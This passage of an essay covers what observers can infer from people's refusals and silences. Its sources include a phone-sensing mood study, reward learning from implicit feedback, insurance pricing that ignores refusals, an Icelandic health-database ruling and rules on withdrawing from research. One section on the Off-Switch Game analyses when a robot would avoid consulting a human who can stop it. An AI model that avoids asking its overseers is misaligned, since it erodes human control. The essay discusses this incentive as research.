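An observer with access to someone's phone may be able to estimate her mood whether or not she answers. Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2026), in *PULSE*, tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic. They used 4,112 diary entries from 50 cancer survivors whose phones had recorded movement, location, screen use and sleep. For each entry, the model could look up the phone data, compare them with the person's usual behaviour and retrieve similar cases before predicting whether positive and negative feelings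 were high for that person.

The model's balanced accuracy was about 59% for both kinds of feeling without the current diary text, and about 72% with it. Balanced accuracy averages the share of high moments and the share of other moments that the model identifies correctly, so guessing scores 50%. When Wang and colleagues gave the model a fixed summary of the phone data instead of letting it search the data, it scored 50 to 51% without the diary.

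If sensitivity and specificity were equal and one patient in five were distressed, a warning from a system with 59% balanced accuracy would raise the probability of distress to about 27%. This is much weaker evidence than a refusal on the ward. Withholding the diary kept people's feelings private to some extent, but it hardly affected predictions of whether someone was available for support, which had a balanced accuracy of 71% without the diary and 72% with it.

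The 59% also depends on other reports, because the model could use the person's earlier entries and labelled cases from 349 other participants. Someone who declined to answer today would still contribute to the estimate through what she wrote last week.

Wang and colleagues tested the system only on prompts that people had answered, because they needed the answers to score it. They point out that whatever stops someone from writing in her diary may also affect the sensors, for instance if she leaves her phone behind. In the Nebraska study, the phone was off for about half of the missing answers, so it would not have been recording the participant's behaviour either. Nobody yet knows how accurate the system would be for someone who chooses not to answer.

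### Random blanks

If ordinary gaps hide refusals, the ward could add more gaps on purpose. As before, deleting half of all ratings at random lowers the probability of distress behind a blank from 60% to about 27%. A distressed patient's rating is then missing with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80. For other patients, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Bayes' rule gives:

P(distressed | blank) = (0.80 × 0.2) / (0.80 × 0.2 + 0.55 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.60 ≈ 27%

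With half as many ratings, the margin of error on a simple average grows by about 41%. For questionnaires with several items, researchers can lose less precision by leaving out only some of the questions at each prompt. *Planned missing data designs in experience sampling research* describes simulations of this approach in which the estimates stayed unbiased and the standard errors were only slightly larger. However, random blanks don't reduce the bias that refusals cause. On the ward, distressed patients still provide 10% of the remaining ratings, although they make up 20% of patients.

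The protection also wears off with repetition. The odds of distress start at 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and each blank multiplies them by 0.80 / 0.55, or about 1.45. After five blanks in a row from a patient whose state does not change, the odds are:

0.25 × (0.80 / 0.55)⁵ ≈ 1.63

This is a probability of about 62%, slightly more than a single refusal would have revealed without the random blanks. With four prompts a day, five blanks in a row take little more than a day. Deleting 90% of ratings would give longer protection, since it would take 34 blanks in a row to pass 60%, but the ward would keep at most a tenth of its data.

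The calculation assumes that patients decide afresh at each prompt. Reiter and Schoedel found that habit was the best predictor of who answers, so repeated blanks from the same person are probably less informative than the calculation implies. In the extreme case, 60% of distressed patients and 10% of others might decline every time, while the rest always answer. Five blanks would then raise the probability of distress to about 54%, and further blanks could never raise it above 60%. So the random blanks delay the leak here too, but the observer eventually learns as much as from one open refusal.

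The software could instead toss a single coin for each patient and delete either all of her ratings or none. For patients who never answer, the probability of distress would then stay at or below 27%, however many blanks followed. But as soon as one rating reaches the ward, the staff know that the software is not deleting that patient's ratings, so every blank from her must be a refusal.

Any version of the remedy fails if the observer can tell which blanks were random, because the observer can then set those aside and treat the rest as refusals, at 60% each. Researchers who plan their missing data know which blanks were random because they chose which questions to leave out. The ward's software would also have this information if it received the ratings before deleting them. The patient's tablet would therefore have to make the deletions itself and send the same empty record for a deletion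 as for a refusal. It would also have to withhold any log of whether she had submitted an answer, because a record of skipped questions, like the one the Nebraska app kept, would show which blanks were hers.

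## Learning systems that read a refusal, and one that may not

Deleting ratings at random only slows an observer who is trying to learn from a patient's blanks. Designers can also decide directly what a learning system may infer from a refusal. In much of the research on how machines learn what people want, researchers treat omissions as evidence and try to learn as much from them as possible. Others have tried to stop a model from learning anything from a refusal.

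### Every act as a choice

Engineers often can't write down exactly what they want a robot to do, so they have it learn a reward function from people's behaviour. A reward function gives better courses of action higher scores. People might demonstrate a task, pick the better of two attempts, push the robot's arm aside or switch the robot off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed interpreting each of these as a "reward-rational" choice, one that comes close to maximising the reward the person has in mind. They also point out that people constantly "leak" information about what they want, which they see as a chance to learn more, although on the burns ward such leaks are a problem.

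To interpret a person's choice, the robot needs a choice set, which is everything the person could have done. If the robot shows her two routes and asks which is better, the set is those two routes. If she demonstrates a route, the set is every route she could have demonstrated, although nobody has listed them.

The robot also needs a grounding function, which maps each option to what the robot would do as a result. For example, it maps the sentence "Avoid the rug" to the routes that miss the rug, because those routes have rewards and the sentence itself does not.

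The Boltzmann formula, which comes from physics, then gives the probability that a person with reward function r picks option c:

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

Here ψ(c) is what the robot does if she picks c, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. β measures how reliably she picks the best option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best one. Jeon and colleagues show that, if all we know is how far a person's choices fall short of the best on average, this formula adds the fewest further assumptions about her. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer from her choice what she probably wants.

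### Silence as approval

The method can learn a good deal even from a signal as simple as switching a robot off. The person's choice set has two options: pressing the switch, which keeps the robot where it is for the rest of the task, and doing nothing, which lets it carry out its plan.

Suppose that the plan is worth either +2 or −2 to her, with equal odds, that stopping is worth 0, and that β is 1. Then:

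P(off | plan worth −2) = e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88

P(off | plan worth +2) = e⁰ / (e⁰ + e²) ≈ 0.12

Since the two values were equally likely initially, the robot becomes about 88% confident in −2 if she presses the switch, and about 88% confident in +2 if she does nothing. It therefore treats silence as approval, and as evidence exactly as strong as pressing the switch. If she stays silent at a second, independent opportunity to stop the same plan, the probability of +2 rises to about 98%.

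This is reasonable if she was watching and knew she could intervene. But suppose that half the time she isn't looking, and so does nothing whatever the plan is worth. She then does nothing with probability 0.94 if the plan is worth +2 and 0.56 if it is worth −2, so her silence should raise the probability of +2 only to about 63%. A robot that assumes she is always watching will still raise it to 88%. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this kind of risk. Nobody observes an implicit choice set, so designers may get it wrong, and the robot will then learn the wrong reward.

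*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses the same framework, including the choice between switching the robot off and doing nothing.

Silence counts as approval here only because the person can speak up only to object; it would count as a complaint if she could speak up only to approve. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that learn from what users do with an answer, such as copying it. A naive system would count every uncopied answer as bad. In the paper's model, a user copies an answer only if she likes it and is inclined to act on it, so an uncopied answer may still be good.

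For example, users might like 60% of answers to factual questions and copy 80% of those they like. There is then a 23% chance that the user liked an uncopied answer. In casual conversation, users might also like 60% of answers but copy only 10% of those. The chance that the user liked an uncopied answer is then 57%, so the lack of a copy is almost no evidence of dislike.

The method estimates both how much users like each answer and how inclined they are to act. Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting training objective is unbiased if the system correctly estimates the probability of each explanation for a silence. Their experiments used answers that people had rated explicitly and simulated which ratings would have led to a click or a copy, so the method is still untested on real users' reasons for staying silent. A good model of those reasons would also reveal more about people who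 were silent on purpose.

### Choosing how to respond

When a robot can learn from several kinds of feedback, a person also chooses which kind to give. Someone who switches the robot off, for example, could have corrected its route instead. Jeon and colleagues call this decision meta-choice and model it by applying the same formula twice. The person first picks a type of feedback according to the reward she expects from using it, then picks a response within that type. A separate number, β₀, measures how reliably she picks the best type.

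In a simple case, a robot is crossing a floor with lava on it to reach a goal worth 1. The lava is equally likely to be harmful, which subtracts 3, or harmless, which subtracts nothing. Every correction the person could make would still send the robot through the lava, so a correction is worth −2 if the lava is harmful and +1 if it is harmless. Switching the robot off is worth 0. With β₀ = 1, the person switches the robot off rather than correcting it 88% of the time if the lava is harmful and 27% of the time if it is harmless. Her choice to switch it off is enough to raise the probability that the lava is harmful from 50% to about 77%.

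Jeon and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid of this kind, with no human participants. A simulated person could correct the robot or switch it off. The researchers arranged the lava in two layouts, so that correcting the robot was better in one and switching it off was better in the other. They compared a robot that learned only from the response itself with one that also learned from the choice of response. In both layouts, the second robot ruled out more of the possible reward functions. When the person corrected it, for instance, it could infer that she cared about reaching the goal, because she had not switched it off. The second robot also lost less reward in new environments, and its advantage grew with β₀. When β₀ was 0, so that the person picked a type of feedback at random, the two robots did equally well.

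In those tests, the robot was given the true value of β₀. In a further simulation it wasn't. If the person was really making a meta-choice, even moderately well, a wrong guess about β₀ did little damage to the robot's beliefs. But if she was picking the type of feedback at random and the robot assumed otherwise, its beliefs were badly distorted and it lost much more reward. Jeon and colleagues conclude that a robot should drop the assumption when people seem poor at choosing between types of feedback. They add in a footnote that people may avoid a type of feedback because it takes more effort, which the robot could model only if it had information about how much effort each type took.

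The three rights over testimony would offer the same kind of choice. Suppose the tablet by the patient's bed had one button to retract a rating and another to revise it. If she retracts her 8, she has passed up the chance to change it to a 5, and a system that learned from meta-choice could take this as a sign that she had no lower number to offer, when she may only have wanted to stop talking about it. Adding rights gives her more control, but it also makes each use of a right more revealing, because the system can compare it with the options she didn't take.

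### What an option to abstain would need

Giving the robot a third button, marked "no comment", might not fix this, because the robot has to do something after she presses it, and she will care what it does.

If the robot carries out its plan, pressing the "no comment" button has the same result as doing nothing. In the earlier example, the formula then gives her a 47% chance of pressing it when the plan is worth +2 and an 11% chance when it is worth −2, so pressing it would make a value of +2 about 81% likely. If the robot stops instead, pressing it makes a value of −2 about 81% likely.

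Tossing a coin between continuing and stopping works better. Abstaining is then worth half as much as the plan, and she has a 24% chance of abstaining whether the plan is worth +2 or −2, so the robot can't tell from her abstention whether she likes the plan. But if the plan might also be worth +4 or −4, her chance of abstaining in those cases is only 12%, because she has more to lose from the wrong result. Abstaining would then reveal that she doesn't care very much.

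A real right to abstain needs an option that people are equally likely to use whatever they value:

P(abstain | r) = P(abstain)

This is the independence condition from the burns ward, and the Boltzmann formula tends to violate it because it makes every choice depend on how much the person values the result. Engineers could write the condition into the robot's model, so that the robot learns nothing when she presses "no comment". The condition would often be false of people, but it could still work as a restriction on the robot, provided that the robot's later behaviour did not depend on her abstention in some other way.

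Such a restriction might make the robot less willing to consult people. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a robot has reason to leave its off switch working. The robot wants to maximise what the human values but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow or stop it. They prove that if the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse for the robot than acting, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad for her.

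If the robot's plan is equally likely to be worth +2 or −2, acting at once and switching off are both worth 0 on average. Waiting for a perfectly rational human to decide is worth 1, since she allows the good plan and stops the bad one. If she makes mistakes at the rate in the earlier example, waiting is worth about 0.76. If she decides by tossing a coin, it is worth 0, and the robot gains nothing by asking her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool. The robot's reason to defer thus comes from what it can learn from her decision. If it learns nothing from an abstention, it has no such reason.

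How much this matters depends on what the robot does when she abstains. Suppose the robot is already 70% confident that the plan is good. Acting at once is worth 0.8, and waiting for her imperfect decision is worth 1.16. If she sometimes abstains for reasons unrelated to the plan, waiting is still better as long as the robot goes ahead when she does. But if the robot has to stop whenever she abstains, waiting is worse than acting at once if she abstains more than about 31% of the time, and a robot with this goal would do better by not asking. Letting it go ahead removes that incentive, but people who want to say nothing must then accept whatever it had planned.

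### A pricing model that ignores refusals

*I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) starts from the opposite concern, that a company might hold a refusal against the person who made it. In its main example, a health insurer requires every customer to give basic details, such as age and state of residence. Customers may also use a fitness app that sends the insurer data about their health. Since people who wear fitness trackers tend to exercise more, the insurer could learn something about the health of those who decline the app and charge them more.

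Removing the column that records who declined would not help, because a blank in the fitness column also shows who declined. Leemann and colleagues instead restrict what the model may do with a blank. For customers who refuse, it may use only their basic details, and it may not predict their costs more accurately, on average, than the best possible model built from the basic details of all customers. A model could only exceed that accuracy by learning something about refusers in particular.

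They then prove which model is the most accurate one that obeys the restriction, and call the result Protected User Consent. For ordinary squared error, the formula has two cases:

Prediction if the customer refuses = E[Y | b]

Prediction if the customer shares z = E[Y | b, shared, z]

Here Y is the customer's cost, b is the basic details and E is the expected, or average, value. A customer who refuses gets the average for everyone with the same basic details, including those who shared. A customer who shares gets the best estimate based on everything she provided.

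Engineers can achieve this by changing the training data, without redesigning the model. For each customer who shared her fitness score, they add a second copy of her record with the score blanked out. In one illustration, three customers in New South Wales have the same basic plan. Two shared their scores and cost $3,000 and $5,000. The third refused and cost $64,000. An ordinary model would link a blank score to a cost of $64,000. After the engineers add the two copies, three records have blank scores, with an average cost of $24,000.

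The number of possible copies doubles with each optional question a customer answers, so the researchers also describe a random version. It draws a record more often the more answers it contains, then deletes each answer with a probability of one half. Unlike the random deletion on the burns ward, this method removes answers only from training examples, so the model can still use everything a customer shares, and the company still knows who refused.

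### How much refusers lose without the rule

Leemann and colleagues used eight real datasets to compare ordinary models' predictions for refusers with those of models that used only basic details. In a dataset for predicting income, where working hours were optional, the ordinary model's predictions for people who withheld them were 18.8% lower than their basic details justified. The paper's claim that refusers can fare almost 20% worse comes from this result. On the insurance data, the gap was 5.2%. In a dataset about reoffending, withholding the number of prior offences reduced the share of refusers who received the favourable prediction from 51% to 33%. With the added copies, predictions for refusers in all eight datasets were close to those from basic details alone. The largest remaining difference was 3.8%, in a dataset of Californian house prices.

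These figures show what a model can do with a refusal, but not how often real refusals are this informative. In six of the datasets, the researchers simulated the refusals and made the chance of each one depend on the value it hid. The other two already had gaps, but one describes a water-treatment plant and the other describes horses with colic, so none of the eight records a person declining to answer. In the experience-sampling studies, where people did miss prompts, the gaps were much harder to predict from mood. If refusals depend only on the basic details, an ideal ordinary model already satisfies the restriction, so the rule changes nothing.

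The restriction reduces accuracy. In another experiment, simulated customers shared data only if it improved their own result. On all six datasets, the protected model was more accurate than one using only basic details, but it achieved just 9% to 46% of the unrestricted model's improvement.

### Who pays for the protection

For example, suppose an insurer has equal numbers of sharers, who cost 3,000 each, and refusers, who cost 7,000 each, and the two groups have identical basic details. Under Protected User Consent, refusers pay the overall average of 5,000 rather than 7,000. If sharers pay their own cost of 3,000, the insurer collects an average of 4,000 per customer but spends an average of 5,000.

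| Pricing rule | Sharer pays | Refuser pays | Insurer's shortfall per customer | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic details only | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 4 million |
| Unrestricted model | 3,000 | 7,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Protected User Consent | 3,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2 million |
| Refusers pay the sharers' average | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 8 million |

Leemann and colleagues prove that their model never predicts worse than one that uses basic details alone, and conclude that the interests of sharers, refusers and the company are compatible. The squared error in the table does fall by half, but the insurer, which broke even with the less accurate model, now loses 1,000 per customer. When everyone paid 5,000, the insurer overcharged sharers enough to make up for undercharging refusers. Now sharers pay the correct price and refusers are still undercharged. If the insurer recovers the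 loss by adding 1,000 to every premium, refusers pay 6,000 and sharers pay 4,000, so sharers bear part of the cost of other people's privacy. They still pay less than the 5,000 they would have paid if nobody had been able to share.

A similar shortfall appears when customers act strategically. Suppose five customers with the same basic details cost the insurer 1,000, 3,000, 5,000, 7,000 and 9,000. If the insurer could charge silent customers whatever their silence implied, their silence would unravel like that of the five job candidates. Fixing the price of silence at 5,000 prevents this. The two cheapest customers share, the two most expensive stay silent, and the middle one pays 5,000 either way. Leemann and colleagues prove that their model is the most accurate one in this situation, as long as the company must charge silent customers the average for their basic details. But the insurer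 collects an average of only 3,800 per customer and spends 5,000. The rule protects silent customers by limiting what they pay, and the most expensive customers benefit most.

The protection can also work against refusers. If refusers cost 3,000 and sharers cost 7,000, refusers would still pay 5,000, with no discount for their lower costs, and the insurer would make a profit of 1,000 per customer.

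### When the report is the missing outcome

The insurance example only partly applies to reports of experience. An insurer eventually pays everyone's medical bills, so it learns what refusers cost even though they never shared their fitness data. It needs those bills to calculate the average of 5,000. On the burns ward, though, the patient withholds the pain rating itself, which is what the software is meant to predict.

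If the ward knew that 20% of all patients were distressed, it could apply the rule by treating every blank as a 20% chance of distress instead of 60%. But the ward has only the 800 ratings that patients entered, 10% of which come from distressed patients. Software that filled in the blanks from those ratings would assign each refuser a 10% chance of distress. This is the rule in the last row of the table, under which refusers pay the sharers' average. Leemann and colleagues show that such a rule, which requires equal average predictions for sharers and refusers with the same basic details, can be less accurate than using the basic details alone.

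The ward would then expect 100 distressed patients among its 1,000, when there are really 200. Even with the correct figure of 20% for each blank, it would expect only 120, counting the 80 who reported distress and 40 of the 200 who left a blank. If it planned its staffing from either estimate, it would have too few nurses. It could avoid this by planning staffing for the whole ward from an estimate that includes the refusals, while forbidding anyone to use that estimate for an individual patient. It would still need another source for the estimate, such as a survey that nearly everyone answered.

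### Predictions from other people's data

Protected User Consent stops a model from learning from the refusal, but it allows the model to predict what the refuser withheld. The formula requires this, since it gives a refuser the best estimate for people with the same basic details. If those details include only her age, the estimate will be vague. If they include the size and depth of her burn, her medication and the time since her last dressing change, the ratings of similar patients may predict hers quite well. Her refusal would then hide very little, even though it would not be held against her.

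Family members can reveal even more about each other. In *Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir vs. The State of Iceland* (2003), a case before the Icelandic Supreme Court, a daughter wanted to keep her dead father's medical records out of a national database. A 1998 law had authorised a private company to build the database from Icelanders' records without their consent, and to link it to genealogical and genetic data. People could opt out by notifying the Medical Director of Health. Their names then went on an "abstainers list", according to *Judgment on the Health Sector Database*, a summary by Persónuvernd, Iceland's data protection authority.

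The father had died in 1991, before he could opt out. In 2000, his daughter's guardian asked the Medical Director to exclude his records, and the Medical Director refused because the law gave relatives no such right. The Supreme Court agreed that the daughter couldn't opt out on his behalf, since personal rights generally end at death. But it accepted that she had a privacy interest of her own, because his records could reveal hereditary characteristics that she might share. The state had offered no expert evidence to the contrary.

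The daughter won, but mainly because the law did too little to keep people in the database anonymous. The plan was to encrypt each patient's identity number and leave out names and exact addresses. The judges accepted that encryption could make the numbers virtually unreadable, but pointed out that someone's age, municipality, marital status, education and profession, together with a particular disease, might still identify them. The law didn't exclude any of these details, and it left the safeguards to regulators without specifying what they should require.

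*An analysis of the Icelandic Supreme Court judgement* (Gertz, 2004) called the date of the ruling "a triumphant day" for the database's opponents. Nobody had begun to compile the database by then, and the court doubted that anyone would. The ruling is a narrower precedent for controlling inference than its result suggests. The court accepted that the daughter could sue because her father's data might reveal information about her. It did not hold that people may forbid every prediction that others' data make possible, and a law that guaranteed anonymity might have survived.

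A right to exclude relatives' records would also be hard to divide among family members. Two of the father's sons had consented in writing to the daughter's case. If one of them had wanted the records in the database, perhaps because he hoped for research on an illness in the family, the court would have had to choose between two people with much the same connection to the data. Excluding one person's record also leaves other relatives' records in place. If a father carries a single copy of a rare genetic variant, each of his children has a 50% chance of inheriting it. If his record is missing but his sister is known to carry the variant, his daughter's chance is still about 25%. If only a first cousin is known to carry it, her chance is about 12.5%.

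The company behind the planned database, known abroad as deCODE genetics, later collected genetic data from many volunteers. By combining the data with Iceland's detailed family trees, it could estimate which variants people carried even if they had never given a sample. In 2013 the data protection authority rejected a plan to extend these estimates to Icelanders who had not consented. Although these people had withheld their own samples, their protection now depended on a rule about how the company could use samples from others.

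Daron Acemoglu and colleagues describe the economic side of this problem in *Too Much Data* (2022). When one user sells her data to an online platform, she also reveals something about other users. They then have less reason to protect their own data, so the platform can pay them less, and people end up sharing too much. Suppose two patients' pain levels follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.9. Once one patient reports her pain, the uncertainty about the other's, measured as variance, falls by 0.9², or 81%. The second patient can withhold only the remaining 19%, and she may decide that so little privacy isn't worth protecting.

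Most patients are far less alike than that. If every pair of patients had a correlation of 0.3, one other patient's report would remove 9% of the uncertainty about hers, and ten reports would remove about 24%. No number of reports could remove more than 30%, because that is all the patients have in common. The ward could learn the other 70% only from her or from more detailed records about her. Each new detail would let the ward compare her with more similar patients, which would raise the correlation and leave her less to withhold.

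## Withdrawing from a research study

A volunteer can usually leave a research study at any time. For most people, this is the closest thing to a right to retract. Leaving stops the researchers from collecting more answers, but whether the volunteer can also withdraw answers already given depends on the country and the kind of study.

Suppose the burns ward is running a trial of a new dressing, and the patient who entered an 8 wants to take it back. She may want to stop taking part and give no more ratings. She may want the researchers to delete the 8 from their files. If they have already calculated an average that includes it, she may want them to recalculate without it. And if a doctor at another hospital has read that average and gone back to the old dressing, she may want to undo the effect of her 8 on his beliefs.

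### What the rules let people take back

American judges wrote *The Nuremberg Code* in 1947, at the end of a trial of Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. Point 9 lets a participant end an experiment on reaching a physical or mental state in which "continuation of the experiment seems to him to be impossible". The participant decides when that is, but because the right depends on being in that state, anyone who uses it is in effect reporting that they can't go on.

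Later codes dropped the condition. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki (1964, last amended October 2024) allows participants to withdraw consent at any time without reprisal. Someone may leave because of severe pain or because they are moving house, so observers learn less from the departure. The association's companion text, the Declaration of Taipei, allows people to withdraw identifiable data from a health database, but only from future use.

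The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies a regulation called the Common Rule to the research it funds. HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires researchers to tell participants that they can stop at any time without penalty, but it does not specify what happens to their data. In guidance from 2010, HHS explains that researchers must stop interviewing or otherwise contacting anyone who withdraws completely, and must stop gathering private information about them from other sources. Researchers may keep and analyse what they already have, even if it identifies the person, or choose to destroy it if the participant asks.

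European law goes further. Article 7(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it, although earlier uses of the data remain lawful. They can then ask for erasure, but researchers may refuse under Article 17(3)(d) if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) reads this exception narrowly in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026*. A study with many participants can usually continue without one person's data, but researchers are more likely to be justified in refusing if they have few participants and each matters to the outcome.

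The people with the best reason to want their data erased may be the least likely to have their request granted. A patient who described her worst week in a study of twelve people is easier to recognise than one of 10,000 who tapped a number on a scale, and her account is harder for the researchers to do without. In large studies, the difficulty is that researchers must judge each request individually. Any one of 500 unhappy participants could leave without doing noticeable damage, but losing all of them would bias the result.

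The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates trials of drugs and medical devices, requires researchers to keep all the data they collected before a participant withdrew (*Data Retention When Subjects Withdraw from FDA-Regulated Clinical Trials*, 2008). The University of Utah's research ethics board (IRB) therefore forbids consent forms that offer to remove these data (*Withdrawing from FDA-Regulated Clinical Trials*). The NIH, the main US funder of medical research, explains that researchers may still check public records after a withdrawal, for instance to see whether the person has died.

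The FDA applies this policy even to emergency trials, in which doctors treat people who are too ill to consent. When someone proposed in 1996 that a patient's representative be allowed to keep the patient's data out of the agency's review, the FDA refused, partly because "the fact of having been in an investigation cannot be taken back". That fact doesn't settle who may use the record. Since these patients never agreed to anything, the policy has to rest on other people's interests.

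UK Biobank holds health data and samples from about 500,000 volunteers. Its *Ethics and Governance Framework* (2007) describes three levels of withdrawal. With "no further contact", UK Biobank stops contacting the volunteer but continues to use her data and to collect more from her health records. With "no further access", it also stops collecting from those records. With "no further use", it also destroys her samples and stops supplying her data to researchers, but keeps some information for auditing.

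| Rule | When a person may stop taking part | What happens to stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Nuremberg Code | When continuing seems impossible to them | No provision |
| Declaration of Helsinki | At any time | Companion declaration allows withdrawal from future use |
| Common Rule, as HHS interprets it | At any time | Researchers may keep or destroy it |
| FDA policy | At any time | Researchers must keep it |
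| GDPR, where research relies on consent | At any time | Erasure on request, with exceptions |
| UK Biobank | At any time | The volunteer chooses |

None of these rules requires researchers to recalculate a finished average. The GDPR does treat a result about one identifiable person, such as a participant's risk score, as personal data, so she can ask for it to be erased, but no rule gives her power over what other people have come to believe.

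### What a deletion reveals

Leaving finished averages alone helps keep a withdrawn patient's rating private. Suppose 20 patients are in the dressing trial and the ward publishes their average rating, 4.00. One patient withdraws, and the ward publishes a corrected average of 3.79. The total has fallen from 20 × 4.00 = 80 to 19 × 3.79 ≈ 72, so readers can work out that her rating was an 8, which they couldn't do from the first average alone. The ward could instead wait until five patients had withdrawn and remove their ratings together. This would reveal only the total of the five ratings, but each rating would stay in the published average for longer.

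Removing data from a shared database creates a similar leak. UK Biobank sends researchers lists of the coded identity numbers of people who have withdrawn, so that the researchers can exclude their data. Anyone who still has an older copy of the data could use the list to look up what those people had reported. The researchers should delete the records, but this is a use restriction, so UK Biobank depends on them to obey it.

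Under the Common Rule, an ethics board can sometimes let researchers use identifiable data without consent, but not if the person was asked for broad consent to future research and refused. A person who refused is therefore better protected than one who was never asked, but only as long as the institution keeps a record of who refused.

### Why a promise to take part doesn't bind

People who sign a contract and then walk away usually owe something. Philosophers disagree about why research participants should be different.

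Sarah Edwards argues in *Research Participation and the Right to Withdraw* (2005) that an absolute right to leave a study can defeat its own purpose. The right exists to respect people's autonomy, but Edwards thinks autonomy is more than acting on whim or not caring what happens to others, and that consent involves some commitment. She would give competent adults a conditional right to withdraw.

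If patients could leave a study of their experiences only under certain conditions, leaving would reveal more about them. Someone would have to know why a patient wanted to leave to decide whether she had met the conditions. If the condition was distress, leaving would reveal that she was distressed, as it does under the Nuremberg Code. A commitment to take part also doesn't settle what happens to data already collected. A patient who promises a month of ratings and leaves after a week has broken her promise about the other three weeks, but she may still have a good reason to want the first week's ratings deleted.

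Eric Chwang (2008) defends a different limit in *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*, arguing that participants may sometimes waive the right. An inalienable right is one that its holder can't give up even if she wants to. Chwang argues that we should presume people can waive their rights, because letting them do so is not coercive and stopping them for their own good is hard to defend. He concludes that none of three possible concerns about research justifies making the right to withdraw inalienable: a waiver might be exploitative, researchers may need intimate access to the body, and what they do may be irreversible.

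A pain rating involves no access to the body, so in that respect the case for allowing waivers is stronger for testimony than for surgery. But irreversibility matters more for testimony, because a hospital can stop an infusion more easily than it can forget what it has learned. A waiver's duration also matters. Chwang distinguishes a waiver of withdrawal from a slavery contract, which gives up all of a person's future freedom. A waiver for one trial ends with the trial, but a patient who waived her right to retract anything she ever told an optimizer could be affected for the rest of her life.

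If patients could waive the right to retract, keeping it would also reveal something about them. Suppose a clinic offers quicker appointments to patients who give up the right. Those who expect no regrets accept, and anyone who keeps the right begins to look as if they have something to hide. Some patients then give it up only to avoid suspicion, just as silence unraveled among the five job candidates. If nobody can waive the right, having it reveals nothing. Chwang argues that coordination problems don't make the right to withdraw inalienable. This is plausible for a single trial, where few outsiders care what a volunteer signed, but less so for an institution that patients depend on and keep returning to.

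In *The Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*, Terrance McConnell (2010) argues, contrary to Chwang, that participants cannot waive this right. The Common Rule supports McConnell's position in practice, because it bans consent forms in which participants waive, or appear to waive, any of their legal rights.

In *The Right to Withdraw from Research*, Owen Schaefer and Alan Wertheimer (2010) name four problems that the right should protect people from: participants know less than researchers, they can't hedge against a bad outcome, nobody can be certain how a study will go, and research may invade the body in ways that participants come to find unacceptable. They add that the right strengthens public trust in research.

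Once a patient has entered her rating of 8, there is no bodily invasion left to stop. More questions about the dressing change might still distress her, but she can prevent them by ending her participation. The gap in knowledge remains, and may even grow, because neither she nor the people who run an optimizer can know what it will be able to infer from her rating in ten years. She also can't insure herself against an inference that nobody has thought of yet.

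These reasons support a right to remove stored data from new uses, because she couldn't foresee those uses. They give much less support to recalculating an average that the researchers described to her before she agreed. UK Biobank's "no further use" option makes roughly this distinction. Public trust could support a broader right if people would refuse to report without one, but it could equally support the FDA's rule if they care more about whether drugs are safe.

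### Why dropout is evidence

People who stay in a trial often differ from those who leave. The Coronary Drug Project, a large American heart trial, gave some patients the cholesterol drug clofibrate and others a placebo. Its researchers reported in 1980 that 15.1% of placebo patients who took at least 80% of their pills died within five years, compared with 28.3% of those who took fewer. The placebo pills contained no drug, so whatever made people take them reliably was probably related to their health.

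Statisticians compare everyone assigned to a treatment with everyone assigned to the alternative, whether or not they completed it. The FDA has long recommended this approach, called intention-to-treat analysis. It works best if researchers keep following people who stop treatment. HHS recommends asking people who leave a clinical trial whether they want to end all participation or only the treatment. If they agree to further interviews, the researchers can still learn how they are.

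If she doesn't agree, they have to estimate what she would have reported. Suppose the dressing trial assigns 100 patients to each dressing, and the average rating with the old one is 4.0. With the new dressing, 70 patients average 3, while the other 30 react badly and average 8. The average for all 100 is 4.5, so the new dressing is worse. But if 20 of the 30 leave before giving a rating, the average for the remaining 80 is 3.6, and the new dressing looks better.

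Filling in the missing ratings from the patients who stayed would repeat the mistake. Statisticians can instead use a tipping-point analysis to find how bad the missing ratings would have to be to reverse the result. Here, the new dressing would be no better than the old one if the 20 missing patients' ratings averaged 5.5. The statisticians then have to judge whether that average is plausible, since they can't determine this from the data.

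If the patients gave ratings on the first day and left on the second, those early ratings would make the estimate much better. This is another reason for the FDA to want them kept. A patient who has left would also still be helping researchers predict the reports she decided not to give.

Some trials use the decision to stop treatment as their main measurement. *Effectiveness of Antipsychotic Drugs in Patients with Chronic Schizophrenia* (Jeffrey Lieberman and colleagues, 2005) compared five drugs over 18 months by how long patients took a drug before stopping it for any reason. The researchers chose this measure because it combined the patient's and the doctor's views of how well the drug worked and how tolerable it was. Of 1,432 patients, 1,061 (74%) stopped early, including 64% of those on olanzapine and 82% of those on quetiapine. The researchers treated stopping as a judgement on the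 drug, and patients who stopped could stay in the study and try another.

A large difference between groups can still reveal little about one person. If a patient was equally likely to be taking olanzapine or quetiapine, learning that she stopped raises the probability that it was quetiapine only to 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.64), or 56%, because most patients on either drug stopped. Her reason for stopping would have revealed much more.

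### Leaving without giving a reason

Participants usually don't have to give a reason for withdrawing. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Consent and Early Withdrawal or Cessation of Participation* (2021), for example, makes it optional for them to explain why they are leaving. If researchers could demand a reason, they could also argue with it or reject it, and some people would stay in a study to avoid the conversation.

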